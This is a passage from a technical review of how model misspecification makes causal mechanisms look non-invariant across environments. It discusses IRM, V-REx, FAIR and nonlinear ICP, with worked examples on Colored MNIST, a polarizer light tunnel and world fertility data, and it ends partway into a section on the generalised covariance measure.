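| Colour imbalance | Share of one of two shades of red, and likewise of green | Colour (spurious) | Stay the same |

As in the original task, the link between colour and label differs between the training environments. Digit imbalance is the cleanest test of apparent non-invariance because it changes the distribution of the causal feature without changing the labelling rule or the label frequencies.

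V-REx beat IRM in all three variants, averaged over three runs with the hyperparameters of Arjovsky and colleagues. A random search then covered 340 hyperparameter settings at each value of $p$, to rule out an unlucky choice for IRM. At small $p$, IRM never beat chance on the test environment. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at $p = 0.1$, and in 2.0% with colour imbalance at $p = 0.2$.

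So V-REx also failed in most trials. Beating chance is also a weak criterion, since a network that learned the opposite of the colour rule would score 90% on the test. An appendix therefore adds a stricter count, which requires training accuracy to be higher than test accuracy. V-REx often still has the higher count when $p$ is below 0.5.

### What a misfit would look like

Suppose a network is too small to learn every digit. It always puts 1, 2, 6 and 7 in the right class, but does so for 3, 4, 8 and 9 only 80% of the time. It therefore classifies 98% of the digits correctly in an environment where the easy digits make up 90% of the images, and 82% where they make up 10%. Measured against the flipped labels, its accuracy is 74% in the first environment and 66% in the second. This shape-based network's accuracy varies by 8 points even though the labelling rule is the same in both environments.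 The colour rule's accuracy varies by 10 points, so a method that selects for stable performance would favour shape only slightly.

But the networks in the experiment were larger than this. The search covered 128 to 4,096 hidden units, and even 128 should be enough to classify most MNIST digits. The greyscale network came within 2 points of the best possible test accuracy, so the class contains a function close to the true mechanism and is not misspecified in the strict sense.

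The colour variant gives further reason to doubt that misfit in shape is the main obstacle. The distribution of shapes does not change in this variant, so misfit in shape could not make the causal predictor look unstable, yet IRM failed just as completely. V-REx also succeeded far less often than with digit imbalance, even though the shift was milder. If misfit in shape were the main obstacle, V-REx should have succeeded more often in the colour variant.

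### A failure that needs no misfit

When the environments barely overlap, a network can use the digit to predict which environment an image comes from. Suppose the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 make up 90% of the first environment and 10% of the second, and 1, 2, 6 and 7 make up the rest of each. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% of the time in the second.

A predictor could always follow colour but assign its prediction a probability of 78% on the first group of digits and 91% on the second. In the first environment, it would be slightly underconfident on the common digits and overconfident on the rare ones. In the second, it would be slightly overconfident on the common digits and underconfident on the rare ones. IRMv1 averages these errors within each environment, with a weight that grows with confidence, and they cancel.

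| Predictor | Cross-entropy, first and second environment | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the risks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 and 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Colour, with 78% and 91% | 0.507 and 0.330 | 0 | 0.008 | 10% |
| Colour, with 80% and 62% | 0.508 and 0.508 | 0.019 | 0 | 10% |

The second predictor has a lower risk than shape in both environments and no penalty, so IRMv1 ranks it above shape for every $\lambda$. This holds even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. The same calculation applies to colour imbalance, with the two shades in place of the two groups of digits. At $p = 0.2$, the probabilities that cancel are about 73% and 92%.

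The third row shows that V-REx has a similar weakness. Its variance penalty rules out the second predictor, but a colour rule that is underconfident on the second group has equal risks across environments, and these are lower than the risks of shape. Shape therefore does not minimize the V-REx objective, so when V-REx did find shape at $p = 0.1$, it must have been because of the path that training took.

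At $p = 0$, even the full version of IRM fails because the environment can be identified from every image, so a rule that uses colour differently in each environment is consistent with all the training data. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point in a dialogue at the end of their paper, saying that IRM offers no advantage if photographs and sketches of birds have representations in entirely different regions.

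### Limited data and limited training

A model class can contain the right function even though training never reaches it. This could be called effective misspecification, and too little data is one cause. Ahuja and colleagues' covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST is a good example. They colour each image at random, then keep or discard it with a probability that depends on whether its colour and label agree. Among the images they keep, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. There is no label noise, so the digit determines the label and the mechanism is the same in every environment.

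| Training images | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% |

With 1,000 images, both methods get nearly half of the test images wrong, although their networks can represent the correct rule. With 60,000, the error is below 10% for both. More data would not improve a misfitting line in this way. However, the selection keeps half of the images of every digit, so only the pairing of digits and colours shifts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of too little data, but it can't show what happens to a misfitting model when the digits themselves shift.

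The length of training also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. Raising it before the network has learned useful features pushes the network towards a constant prediction, much as strict IRMv1 did with the straight lines. If it is raised too late, the network has already memorized the training images, and both penalties are close to zero whatever features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves for IRMv1 that if the summed training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. A very flexible network can therefore pass the invariance test by overfitting, whereas in the quadratic example the true cause failed the test because the model class was too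 small.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, come closest to separating these explanations. In their version, digits 0 to 4 make up 60% of one training environment and 20% of the other, so both contain plenty of every digit. They first replace the images with a table of the 20 combinations of digit and colour, and directly optimize for independence between the label and the environment given the representation. This reduces the test error as it should. But when they train a neural network on the images with IRM, the network ends up far from that solution.

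They repeated the experiment with a convolutional network, which is suited to images, and got much the same result. They attribute this to the objective, because a predictor can satisfy IRMv1 without meeting the full requirement, and the gradient of the penalty becomes too small to guide training. The colour rule with 78% and 91% is consistent with this explanation, since it has no IRMv1 penalty even though the label still depends on the environment given the rule's prediction. However, both of their networks can recognise digits, so the comparison provides little evidence about a network that can't.

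A decisive experiment would keep the digit shift fixed and vary the network's capacity, from a linear classifier on the pixels to a wide network, with ample data and the same training schedule. It would start with greyscale images, to rule out interference from colour, and measure the penalty on the best pooled predictor. If misfit is the cause, that penalty should shrink towards zero as capacity grows. Adding colour back would show whether the small networks are also the ones that rely on it. The 340-setting search varied the width at random, but the paper doesn't break down the results by width.

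### Linear heads on frozen features

A model built on a large pretrained network can still be misspecified, even though such networks can represent almost anything. Many people keep the pretrained network frozen and train only a linear classifier, or *head*, on its features. The model class then contains the true mechanism only if the conditional mean (or, for classification, the log-odds) is linear in those features.

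Frozen features often contain what a robust predictor needs. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining the last layer restored accuracy on subgroups, although the network had learned its features from data with spurious correlations. This result doesn't show whether the best last layer stays the same when the content of the inputs shifts. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) assume a linear conditional mean before concluding that the best linear fits agree. They also note that ordinary training frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, but they give reasons other than misspecification: the training environments typically don't identify the invariant features, and those features alone may predict weakly in a particular target environment.

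The text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, described earlier, used a linear head of this kind. The head takes 768 numbers per text and is the only part either method trains, so both methods search the same set of functions. The tasks were to predict whether a book review is helpful, the topic of a news article and the genre of a film, with roughly 88,000 to 128,000 texts each. IRMv1 gained a lot under a reversed shortcut but lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on data that resembled the training set.

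Some such loss in performance is unavoidable because the shortcut does help on that data. Model misfit could add to the loss, though the environments differed mainly in the strength of the shortcut.

Naturally occurring environments are a harder test for IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when the researchers built them to differ in a known bias. Genres differ in vocabulary and subject matter, so a linear head could need different weights in each even if the rule for the label is the same. The genres may also differ too little in the bias for IRM to detect it.

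A version of the digit experiment could separate these two explanations by giving the environments different mixes of topics, keeping the labelling rule and the shortcut's strength fixed, and comparing a linear head with a deeper one on the same frozen features. If the best linear heads differ between environments but the best deeper heads do not, the cause is the restriction to linear heads.

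## An optical device with a known physical law

Nobody can write down the rule that turns pixels into a digit, so it is hard to say whether a network misfits handwritten digits, but in optics the physical laws are known. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled devices they built to test statistical methods on real data with known causes. One of them, the light tunnel, contains a mechanism that no straight line can represent.

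### The light tunnel and Malus's law

The tunnel has a light source at one end, with separate settings for red, green and blue ($R$, $G$ and $B$). The light travels through two linear polarizers, which are filters that pass only light vibrating in one direction. Motors turn the polarizers to chosen angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Sensors before, between and after the polarizers each take an infrared reading ($I_1$, $I_2$, $I_3$) and a visible-light reading ($V_1$, $V_2$, $V_3$). The device also records the current $C$ that the source draws. It takes up to ten measurements a second without supervision, so large datasets are easy to collect.

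Light that has passed the first polarizer vibrates in one direction only. Malus's law gives the fraction of it that the second polarizer lets through:

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

All of it passes when the two filters are parallel, half at a difference of 45°, and none at 90°.

The causal graph comes from background knowledge and randomized experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes later measurements of the second. (A missing arrow is weaker evidence, since Gamella and colleagues could have overlooked a small effect.)

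The colours act linearly on the sensors, so a linear model still predicts well under covariate shift. Gamella and colleagues fitted several linear regressions to predict $I_1$, the infrared reading in front of the polarizers, and tested them on data in which they had changed the colours, the sensor settings or the angle of the first polarizer. The regression on $R$, $G$ and $B$ alone had the most stable error, even though the colours shifted in some of the tests. Regressions with extra, non-causal inputs did better on the training distribution but worse when an intervention affected those inputs.

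Gamella and colleagues tried to recover the whole causal graph with two standard algorithms, GES for observational data and UT-IGSP for interventional data. Both recovered the effects of the colours but had difficulty with those of the polarizer angles.

### FAIR: a predictor trained against an adversary

Gu and colleagues used the tunnel to test their own method, FAIR, short for focused adversarial invariance regularization. It trains a predictor $g$ against an adversary that looks, in each environment, for a function $f_e$ of the chosen inputs that correlates with the residual $Y - g(X)$. If it finds one, the predictor has left something unexplained there. The objective is

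$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{f_e \in \mathcal{F}_g} \; \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(Y, g(X))\big] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - g(X))\,f_e(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_e(X)^2\big].$$

The predictor comes from the function class $\mathcal{G}$ and the tests from the class $\mathcal{F}$, which must be at least as large. The subscript in $\mathcal{F}_g$ restricts the tests to the inputs that $g$ uses, and "focused" refers to this restriction. Without it, a test could use an effect of the target, which always correlates with the noise, and the true mechanism would fail the test.

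To see what the penalty measures, let $S$ be the inputs that $g$ uses and let $r_e = \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_S] - g$ be what $g$ misses in environment $e$. Completing the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-g)f_e - \tfrac{1}{2}f_e^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_e[r_e^2] - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f_e - r_e)^2\big].$$

The best test is therefore $r_e$ itself, or the function in $\mathcal{F}_g$ closest to it. If the tests can be any function, the penalty is half the mean squared distance between the predictor and the true conditional mean. If the tests were limited to multiples of the prediction, the penalty would be $(\mathbb{E}_e[g(Y-g)])^2 / (2\,\mathbb{E}_e[g^2])$, which is the IRMv1 penalty up to a scale factor. IRMv1 thus checks the residual against only the prediction, rather than the whole class of functions that FAIR uses.

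The choice of the two classes amounts to an assumption about the mechanism:

| Predictors $\mathcal{G}$ | Tests $\mathcal{F}$ | Structure the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | None |
| Linear | Linear, plus a chosen transform of each input | Nearly linear |
| Linear | Any function (neural network) | Linear |
| Additive | Any function (neural network) | A sum of functions of single inputs |
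| Any function (neural network) | Any function (neural network) | None |

The "none" in the first row needs a qualification. With linear functions in both classes, the method allows a nonlinear conditional mean, but it requires the best linear predictor on the chosen inputs to be the same in every environment. A curved mechanism violates this requirement when the distribution of its causes shifts.

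In the two-input example from the section on IRM and V-REx, the cause $X_1$ has mean 0 in one environment and mean 2 in the other, and $X_2$ is an effect of the target. When both FAIR classes are linear, the best fit for each set of inputs is the pooled least-squares fit. At $\gamma = 36$, the value that Gu and colleagues suggest for causal discovery, the objective is 20.3 for $X_1$ alone, 5.2 for both inputs and 4.5 for $X_2$ alone, so FAIR would select the effect and drop the cause.

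If the predictors include the true curve, $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2$, the true mechanism scores best when $\gamma$ is large enough. But $\gamma = 36$ is still too small, because the function $0.6\,(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2) + 0.4x_2$ scores 0.90, which is lower, and so better, than the true mechanism's 1.00.

### A richer test exposes misfit in one environment

If we use only the input $X_1$ and the environment with mean 0, the best line is $0.25 + x_1$, which leaves a residual of $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 - 0.25$. Linear tests don't detect this residual, because least squares has already removed every linear trend. A test class that contains $x_1^2$ detects it and gives a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.125 = 0.0625$. This calculation uses only one environment, so a change in the mechanism can't cause the penalty.

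An analyst could use this as a diagnosis, but FAIR counts the penalty against the input. The line scores $0.625 + 0.0625\gamma$. The constant 0.25, which uses no inputs, has a risk of 1.125 and no penalty. For any $\gamma$ above 8, FAIR with linear predictors and rich tests selects the constant and drops the only cause. When the mechanism is linear, the same combination is an advantage, because curvature in the residual then indicates that the predictor includes a spurious feature. Gu and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough to identify the causes.

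### What FAIR found in the tunnel

Gu and colleagues took $I_3$, the infrared reading behind both polarizers, as the target and gave their method 11 inputs: the three colours ($R$, $G$, $B$), the two angles ($\theta_1$, $\theta_2$), the other five sensor readings and the current. Of these, only the colours and angles are true causes of $I_3$. The input easiest to mistake for a cause is $V_3$, the visible reading of the same sensor. Two small LEDs beside that sensor affect both readings and are not among the inputs, so $V_3$ carries information about $I_3$ that the five causes lack.

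The first environment was the undisturbed tunnel. In the second, the experimenters weakly intervened on one of the five sensor readings at a time, choosing $V_3$ for a third of the observations and each of the others for a sixth. Each of 100 trials used 1,000 observations from each environment.

FAIR recovered the five causes with neural networks in both classes, but missed the two angles with linear functions in both. The nonlinear version of ICP selected nothing, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its conservative construction and its need for more varied environments. They also ranked the inputs by their importance in a random forest, a standard flexible predictor. This ranking missed green, blue and both angles, and wrongly selected $I_1$ and $I_2$.

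They then tested the fitted models on five further datasets, each with a strong intervention on one sensor reading. A network trained on only the true causes had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of about 0.91 in all five, and a linear model on the same causes scored about 0.04 lower. A network trained on all 11 inputs beat both when $V_3$ was undisturbed, but its $R^2$ fell by 0.2 when the intervention was on $V_3$. FAIR with networks, refitted on the inputs it had selected, did almost exactly as well as the network trained on the true causes. The strong interventions pushed the readings well outside their training range, but Gu and colleagues shifted each reading back to its training mean before predicting, which made the test slightly easier.

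A gap of 0.04 is surprisingly small for a law as curved as this one. If $I_3$ were brightness times $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, with each colour uniform from zero to its maximum and both angles uniform over a half-turn, a linear model would explain between a sixth and a third of the variance, depending on how much each colour contributes. The linear model fitted to the tunnel data explained about 0.87 of the variance. So either the angles covered a limited range or much of the infrared light gets through at any angles.

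### Invisible is not the same as non-invariant

The interventions changed sensor readings, not the colours or the angles, so the distribution of the causal features was the same in both environments. The mechanism and the best linear fit on the five causes were also the same. There was therefore no reason for a linear test to reject the five causes, and the linear failure is not a case of apparent non-invariance.

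The angles dropped out because a line captures almost none of the variation in a squared cosine. If both angles are independent and uniform over a half-turn, then for any fixed $\theta_1$ the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is uniform over all orientations, and its squared cosine averages to one half. The mean intensity is therefore the same for every value of $\theta_1$, so even a flexible curve in $\theta_1$ alone would be flat. Only the two angles together carry any information.

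In that case, the predictor class cannot capture the angles' effect, because their best coefficient is zero in every environment. This failure is milder than apparent non-invariance because the colours alone still form an invariant set, so a linear method returns some of the causes and no false ones.

### Rotating the polarizers

It would take only a different choice of angles to turn one failure into the other. Hold the colours fixed and the second polarizer at 0°, and scale the brightness so that the target is $\cos^2\theta_1$ plus noise. Let $\theta_1 = c + U$, where $U$ is uniform between $-30°$ and $30°$. Then

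$$\cos^2\theta_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2c\,\cos 2U - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2c\,\sin 2U.$$

The middle term is symmetric in $U$ and adds nothing to the covariance with $U$. The slope of the best line is therefore

$$b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2c \;\frac{\mathbb{E}[U \sin 2U]}{\mathbb{E}[U^2]} \approx -0.89\,\sin 2c \quad \text{per radian},$$

which depends on the centre of the range. The first three rows of the table apply this formula, and the last two use a full half-turn.

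| Range of $\theta_1$ | Slope per 10° | Variation in $\cos^2\theta_1$ that the line explains | Mean intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −75° to −15° | +0.156 | 99.7% | 0.50 |
| −30° to 30° | 0 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 15° to 75° | −0.156 | 99.7% | 0.50 |
| −90° to 90° | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| −45° to 135° | −0.053 | 61% | 0.50 |

Between 15° and 75° the squared cosine is so close to a straight line that no residual plot would look suspicious. The slope has the opposite sign between −75° and −15°, and is zero in between. The last two rows cover the same physical orientations, because a half-turn leaves a polarizer's orientation unchanged, so their slopes differ only because the angles are numbered from a different origin.

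Suppose the first environment uses angles from −75° to −15° and the second uses angles from 15° to 75°. A linear method would reject $\theta_1$, because its slope changes sign, and accept the set of inputs without it, because the mean intensity is 0.50 in both environments. The angle would be missing from the output, just as it was in the experiment of Gu and colleagues, where nothing had moved. An analyst who saw only the list of selected inputs could not tell the two cases apart.

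With angle ranges of −30° to 30° and 15° to 75°, the outcome is probably worse. The slope of $\theta_1$ still changes, but leaving the angle out no longer helps, because the mean intensity falls from 0.91 to 0.50. Both readings of the third sensor depend on the same squared cosine, so with fixed colours $I_3$ is a linear function of the visible reading $V_3$ at every angle, apart from sensor noise. If that noise is small, a linear test would tend to accept $V_3$ and reject the angle. The simulated example of Heinze-Deml and colleagues, in which linear ICP returns an effect of the target, also needed the same curve in two equations. That looked contrived, but here the shared curve follows from the physics.

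Gu and colleagues did not test their linear method on a curved mechanism whose causes shift. In their linear simulations, interventions affect every variable except the target, so the causes shift, but the target is linear in its causes. In the tunnel, the mechanism is curved but the causes do not shift. The tunnel could provide the missing test with little effort, since the motors can turn the polarizers to a different range in each environment without disturbing the sensors.

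### Later studies on the same device

Other researchers have since used the tunnel, but none of their reported results settles the question. In *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance*, Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit (2024) look for causes in a single environment. For a yes-or-no target, they divide each squared residual by the model's predicted variance, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, and average the results. Under the true mechanism, this average, called the Pearson risk, is 1 for any distribution of the inputs. They keep the input sets that pass a test of this property and choose among them with a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes size.

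Their target was whether $I_2$, the infrared reading between the polarizers, exceeded 2,000. Light reaching that sensor has passed through only one filter, and their causal graph has no arrow from either angle to the target. The angles are not among their nine candidate inputs either, so Malus's law does not apply. They also removed two true causes, the LEDs beside the second sensor, because these did not help predict the target. Gamella and colleagues found that the LEDs have a visible effect only when the main light is dim or the polarizers are crossed, so the values of the other inputs can hide a cause in this way too.

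From 10,000 observations, the method of Polinelli and colleagues selected red, green and all three visible readings. It missed blue, and the visible readings are not causes. Polinelli and colleagues suspect that these stand in for blue, and also make up for a logistic model of the wrong shape. The second explanation is plausible. If the true probability is $p$ and the model's is $\hat{p}$, the Pearson risk is

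$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(1-p) + (p - \hat{p})^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\right],$$

which need not be 1 when $\hat{p} \neq p$, and which then changes with the distribution of the inputs. The true causes can fail this test without any second environment, much as they failed FAIR's richer tests.

*EML-CD* (Asanuma, 2026) learns a causal graph together with a formula for each arrow. The formulas are small trees built from a single operation, $\exp(x) - \ln(y)$, and deeper trees can express more. Asanuma tested the method on the polarizers, using six tunnel variables governed by Malus's law, and scored the graphs with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows found).

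| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with model selection | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.273 |
| Trees of depth 2, one input each | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| Trees of depth 3, one input each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trees on pairs of inputs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Trees on pairs, candidates limited to intervened variables | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Trees with one input each can only add up separate effects, so they cannot reproduce $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, which contains products of functions of the two angles. Using pairs of inputs lets the method form the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$. This raised recall but also introduced false arrows from effects and correlated variables, which Asanuma then ruled out using the record of interventions. The numbers are consistent with a graph that has six true arrows. The methods that found any true arrows found two or three,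 so one more or less would change the ranking. Still, the deeper trees found none, so their extra flexibility did not help here.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address a different situation, in which the mechanism for the target changes and only part of the relationship stays fixed. They report that their classifier consistently beat standard and invariance-based methods on tunnel data. The tunnel can produce real changes as well as apparent ones. If the angles are not among the inputs and someone rotates the first polarizer from a range around 0° to one around 45°, the mean intensity for the same colours drops from 0.91 to 0.50. The distribution of the target given the available inputs has then changed, and even a more flexible function of the colours could not fit both environments.

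## Fertility across continents and the price of a wider class

For the light tunnel, Malus's law specifies which functions the predictor class needs. No such law links fertility to child mortality or income, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues used flexible regressions, such as random forests, to learn the shape of the relationship from data. Their study of world fertility illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a wider class.

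### The data

The data come from the United Nations. The target is the logarithm of the total fertility rate, roughly the number of children per woman, in a given country and year. The nine candidate causes are infant mortality, under-five mortality, education spending, exports, imports, GDP per capita, GDP growth, girls' primary education and the urban share of the population. The environments are six continents, with North and South America counted separately.

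The inputs differ between continents. Most African countries have child mortality well above European levels, for example. A curved response to child mortality could therefore look non-invariant in straight-line fits.

The analysis assumes that a country's continent affects fertility only through the nine inputs, and that no important common cause is missing. Heinze-Deml and colleagues say that both assumptions are debatable. They don't report linear ICP on these data, so the study doesn't show how badly a linear model would have done.

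Their reasoning has a precedent in demography. They recount a 1995 study by Adrian Raftery and colleagues that compared two explanations for falling fertility in Iran, economic growth and new ideas about family life. Growth took off in 1955 and fertility began to fall in 1959, but the new ideas spread mostly from 1967, too late to explain the start of the decline. The study therefore favored the economic explanation and concluded that lower child mortality was the key factor. The cross-continent fertility study applies the same test to continents instead of years.

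### Nonlinear ICP and its six tests

Nonlinear ICP keeps the recipe of ICP and changes only the test, which now asks whether $Y$ is independent of the environment given $X_S$.

The *invariant residual distribution test* is the nonlinear counterpart of the fast test of Peters and colleagues:

1. Pool the data from all environments and fit one flexible regression of $Y$ on $X_S$.
2. For each environment, compare its residuals with those from all the other environments. One option is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. Another combines a Wilcoxon test for a shift in location with Levene's test for a difference in variance.
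3. Multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, and reject $S$ if the result is below $\alpha$.

This test assumes that the noise has constant variance. The *invariant conditional quantile test*, which the fertility study uses, does not:

1. Pool the data and estimate several quantiles of $Y$ given $X_S$ with a quantile regression forest. The simulations use the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.
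2. For each quantile, mark every observation as above or below its predicted value.
3. For each environment, use Fisher's exact test to check whether the share of observations above is the same inside that environment as outside it.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons as before. Six continents and three quantiles would make 18.

The other four tests take different routes:

- The kernel test measures the dependence between $Y$ and the environment that remains after conditioning on $X_S$.
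- The residual prediction test fits $Y$ with a set of basis functions and checks whether a random forest can still predict anything in the residuals.
- Invariant environment prediction checks whether knowing $Y$ helps to guess the environment once $X_S$ is known.
- Invariant target prediction checks whether knowing the environment helps to predict $Y$ once $X_S$ is known, and it misses changes that affect only the noise variance.

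### Three accepted sets and an empty answer

With nine inputs there are 512 subsets. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Heinze-Deml and colleagues list three accepted sets:

- under-five mortality;
- infant mortality, imports and urban share;
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita.

No input appears in all three, so ICP returns nothing. This happens because infant and under-five mortality are so highly correlated that either can replace the other, and the intersection then drops both.

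To recover some information from this, they use *defining sets*. A defining set contains at least one member of every accepted set, and no smaller subset of it does. If the test accepts the true causes, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every defining set contains at least one true cause. Here the first accepted set requires every defining set to include under-five mortality. Adding infant mortality covers the other two accepted sets. Six more defining sets, each with three members, come from instead adding one of two inputs from the second set and one of three from the third. The smallest of the seven is {infant mortality, under-five mortality}. With 90% confidence, at least one of these two is a cause, but the data do not show which.

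None of the accepted sets contains another. That would be odd in a complete list, because the true causes plus an input that fertility does not affect should also form an invariant set. If the list gives only the smallest accepted sets, adding the larger ones would change neither the intersection nor the defining sets.

The accepted models also give bounds on the effect of an intervention. For Nigeria in 1993, changing only one of the two mortality rates has no consistent predicted effect across the models, because some of them exclude that rate. Raising both rates increases predicted fertility in every accepted model. For most African countries in 2013, they all predict that lowering both rates to European levels would lower fertility.

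### Predicting a continent that was left out

As a check, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time, ran nonlinear ICP on the other five, and predicted each missing country's change in log fertility from 1973 to 2008. The prediction interval is the union of the intervals from all accepted models. Its guaranteed coverage is $1 - 2\alpha$, since the test may reject the true causes and the interval for the right model may miss the actual change. They compared this method with a random forest on all nine inputs and with a crude baseline that predicts the average change on the other continents.

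| Promised coverage | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, all inputs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Average change elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Only nonlinear ICP reaches the nominal coverage at every level. Part of its advantage comes from taking a union of intervals over several models, which is wider than the interval from any one of them. At the 0.95 level, the crude baseline does just as well. The intervals also describe average fertility given the inputs, while the observed changes include noise, which lowers the coverage of the random forest's narrow intervals.

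The random forest is very flexible, so too narrow a model class does not explain its poor coverage. It uses all nine inputs, whether or not they are causes, and ignores the uncertainty about which ones are. There is no comparison with linear ICP on the same held-out continents, which would have shown what the flexible fit adds.

### Power in simulations

Heinze-Deml and colleagues also compared the six tests in the simulations where linear ICP mostly returned the empty set. With all six, the output included a false cause slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. Their measure of power is the number of inputs in both the output and the true set, divided by the number in either. Two empty sets count as a perfect match. Most methods averaged about 0.4.

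That average overstates performance, because two of the six possible targets have no causes, so an empty output is correct for them. For a target with one cause, the best score was about a third. With three causes it was about a tenth, because a test often accepts a subset of the causes and the intersection then drops the rest. The most reliable choice was the residual distribution test that fits a generalized additive model (a sum of smooth curves, one per input) and then applies the Wilcoxon and Levene tests. It was the best or nearly the best for every target that has causes.

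A small worked example in the same paper shows two ways an empty output can arise. The causal chain is $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, the target is $X_2$, and there are six environments. Of 15 variants of the six tests, seven returned the correct answer, $X_1$, and eight returned nothing. Five of those eight rejected the true set, $\{X_1\}$, while the other three accepted it along with too many other sets. Two variants used the same kind of random-forest fit but gave different results for the true set, because one compared residuals with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the other with the Wilcoxon and Levene tests.

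So a low rate of false causes doesn't show that the test treats the true causes correctly, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out themselves.

### Why every test needs some class

We cannot avoid choosing a class by using a test that makes no assumptions, because no useful test of this kind exists when the variable to condition on is continuous. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. They showed that if a test rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever conditional independence holds, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever conditional independence fails. Such a test has no more power than one that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability $\alpha$.

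The proof hides information in digits that nobody looks at. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate it with the thirtieth decimal place of a number, and the idea carries over to environments. Suppose the mechanism really changes, from $Y = X + \varepsilon$ in the first environment to $Y = 3X + \varepsilon$ in the second. Now compare this with a world that has a single mechanism,

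$$m(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if the thirtieth decimal of } x \text{ is even,} \\ 3x & \text{if it is odd,} \end{cases}$$

where the first environment contains only even values and the second only odd ones. Here the mechanism is fixed and only the inputs shift, yet on any ordinary computer the data look the same as before. A test that detects the change in the first world will raise a false alarm in the second.

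This is the most extreme form of apparent non-invariance. No one would fit a class that contains $m$, so every practical method is misspecified for it. Ruling out such a function requires an assumption about how irregular the mechanism can be, which amounts to choosing a predictor class. The result needs a continuous input, because if $X$ takes only a few values, one can compare the environments at each value.

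Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers the comparison of two conditional distributions. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves this for two samples of fixed size, the usual situation with two environments. Methods that directly test whether two samples with different inputs share one conditional distribution, such as the one in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020), therefore also need assumptions.

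### A flexible fit is biased too

A study of the kernel test by He and colleagues traced its false rejections in practice to errors in the estimated conditional means, not to hidden digits. If those means were known exactly, a valid test with real power would exist. They also found that tuning the kernel to detect more real dependence tends to produce more false rejections.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. For the target with a single cause, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made the results worse. They attribute this to a small bias in the flexible fit that, with enough data, makes the test falsely detect a difference between environments.

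The quadratic example shows how this can happen. Take a regression tree that cuts $x$ into steps of width 0.5 and predicts the average of $Y$ within each step. In the step from 0.75 to 1.25, the observations from the environment with mean 2 lie about 0.08 further to the right than those from the environment with mean 0. The curve is rising there, so their $Y$ is higher by about 0.16, and so are their residuals. Over all the steps, the mean residuals of the two environments differ by about 0.039. An ordinary 5% test for equal means then rejects the true cause at these rates:

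| Observations per environment | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting $X$ | under 1% | about 21% | about 86% |

Narrower steps reduce the gap, and with one input an analyst can narrow them fast enough as the data grow, but this gets harder with more inputs. If the steps shrink at the best rate for prediction with $d$ inputs, the gap is of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, while the sampling error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Once $d$ exceeds 2, the gap shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so the test will eventually reject the true causes. Methods smoother than step functions do better, but a regression that predicts well may still be too biased for a test of invariance.

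### Tests that tolerate some misfit

Shah and Peters follow their negative result with a practical proposal, the *generalised covariance measure*. With two environments labelled $E = 0$ and $E = 1$, it works as follows:
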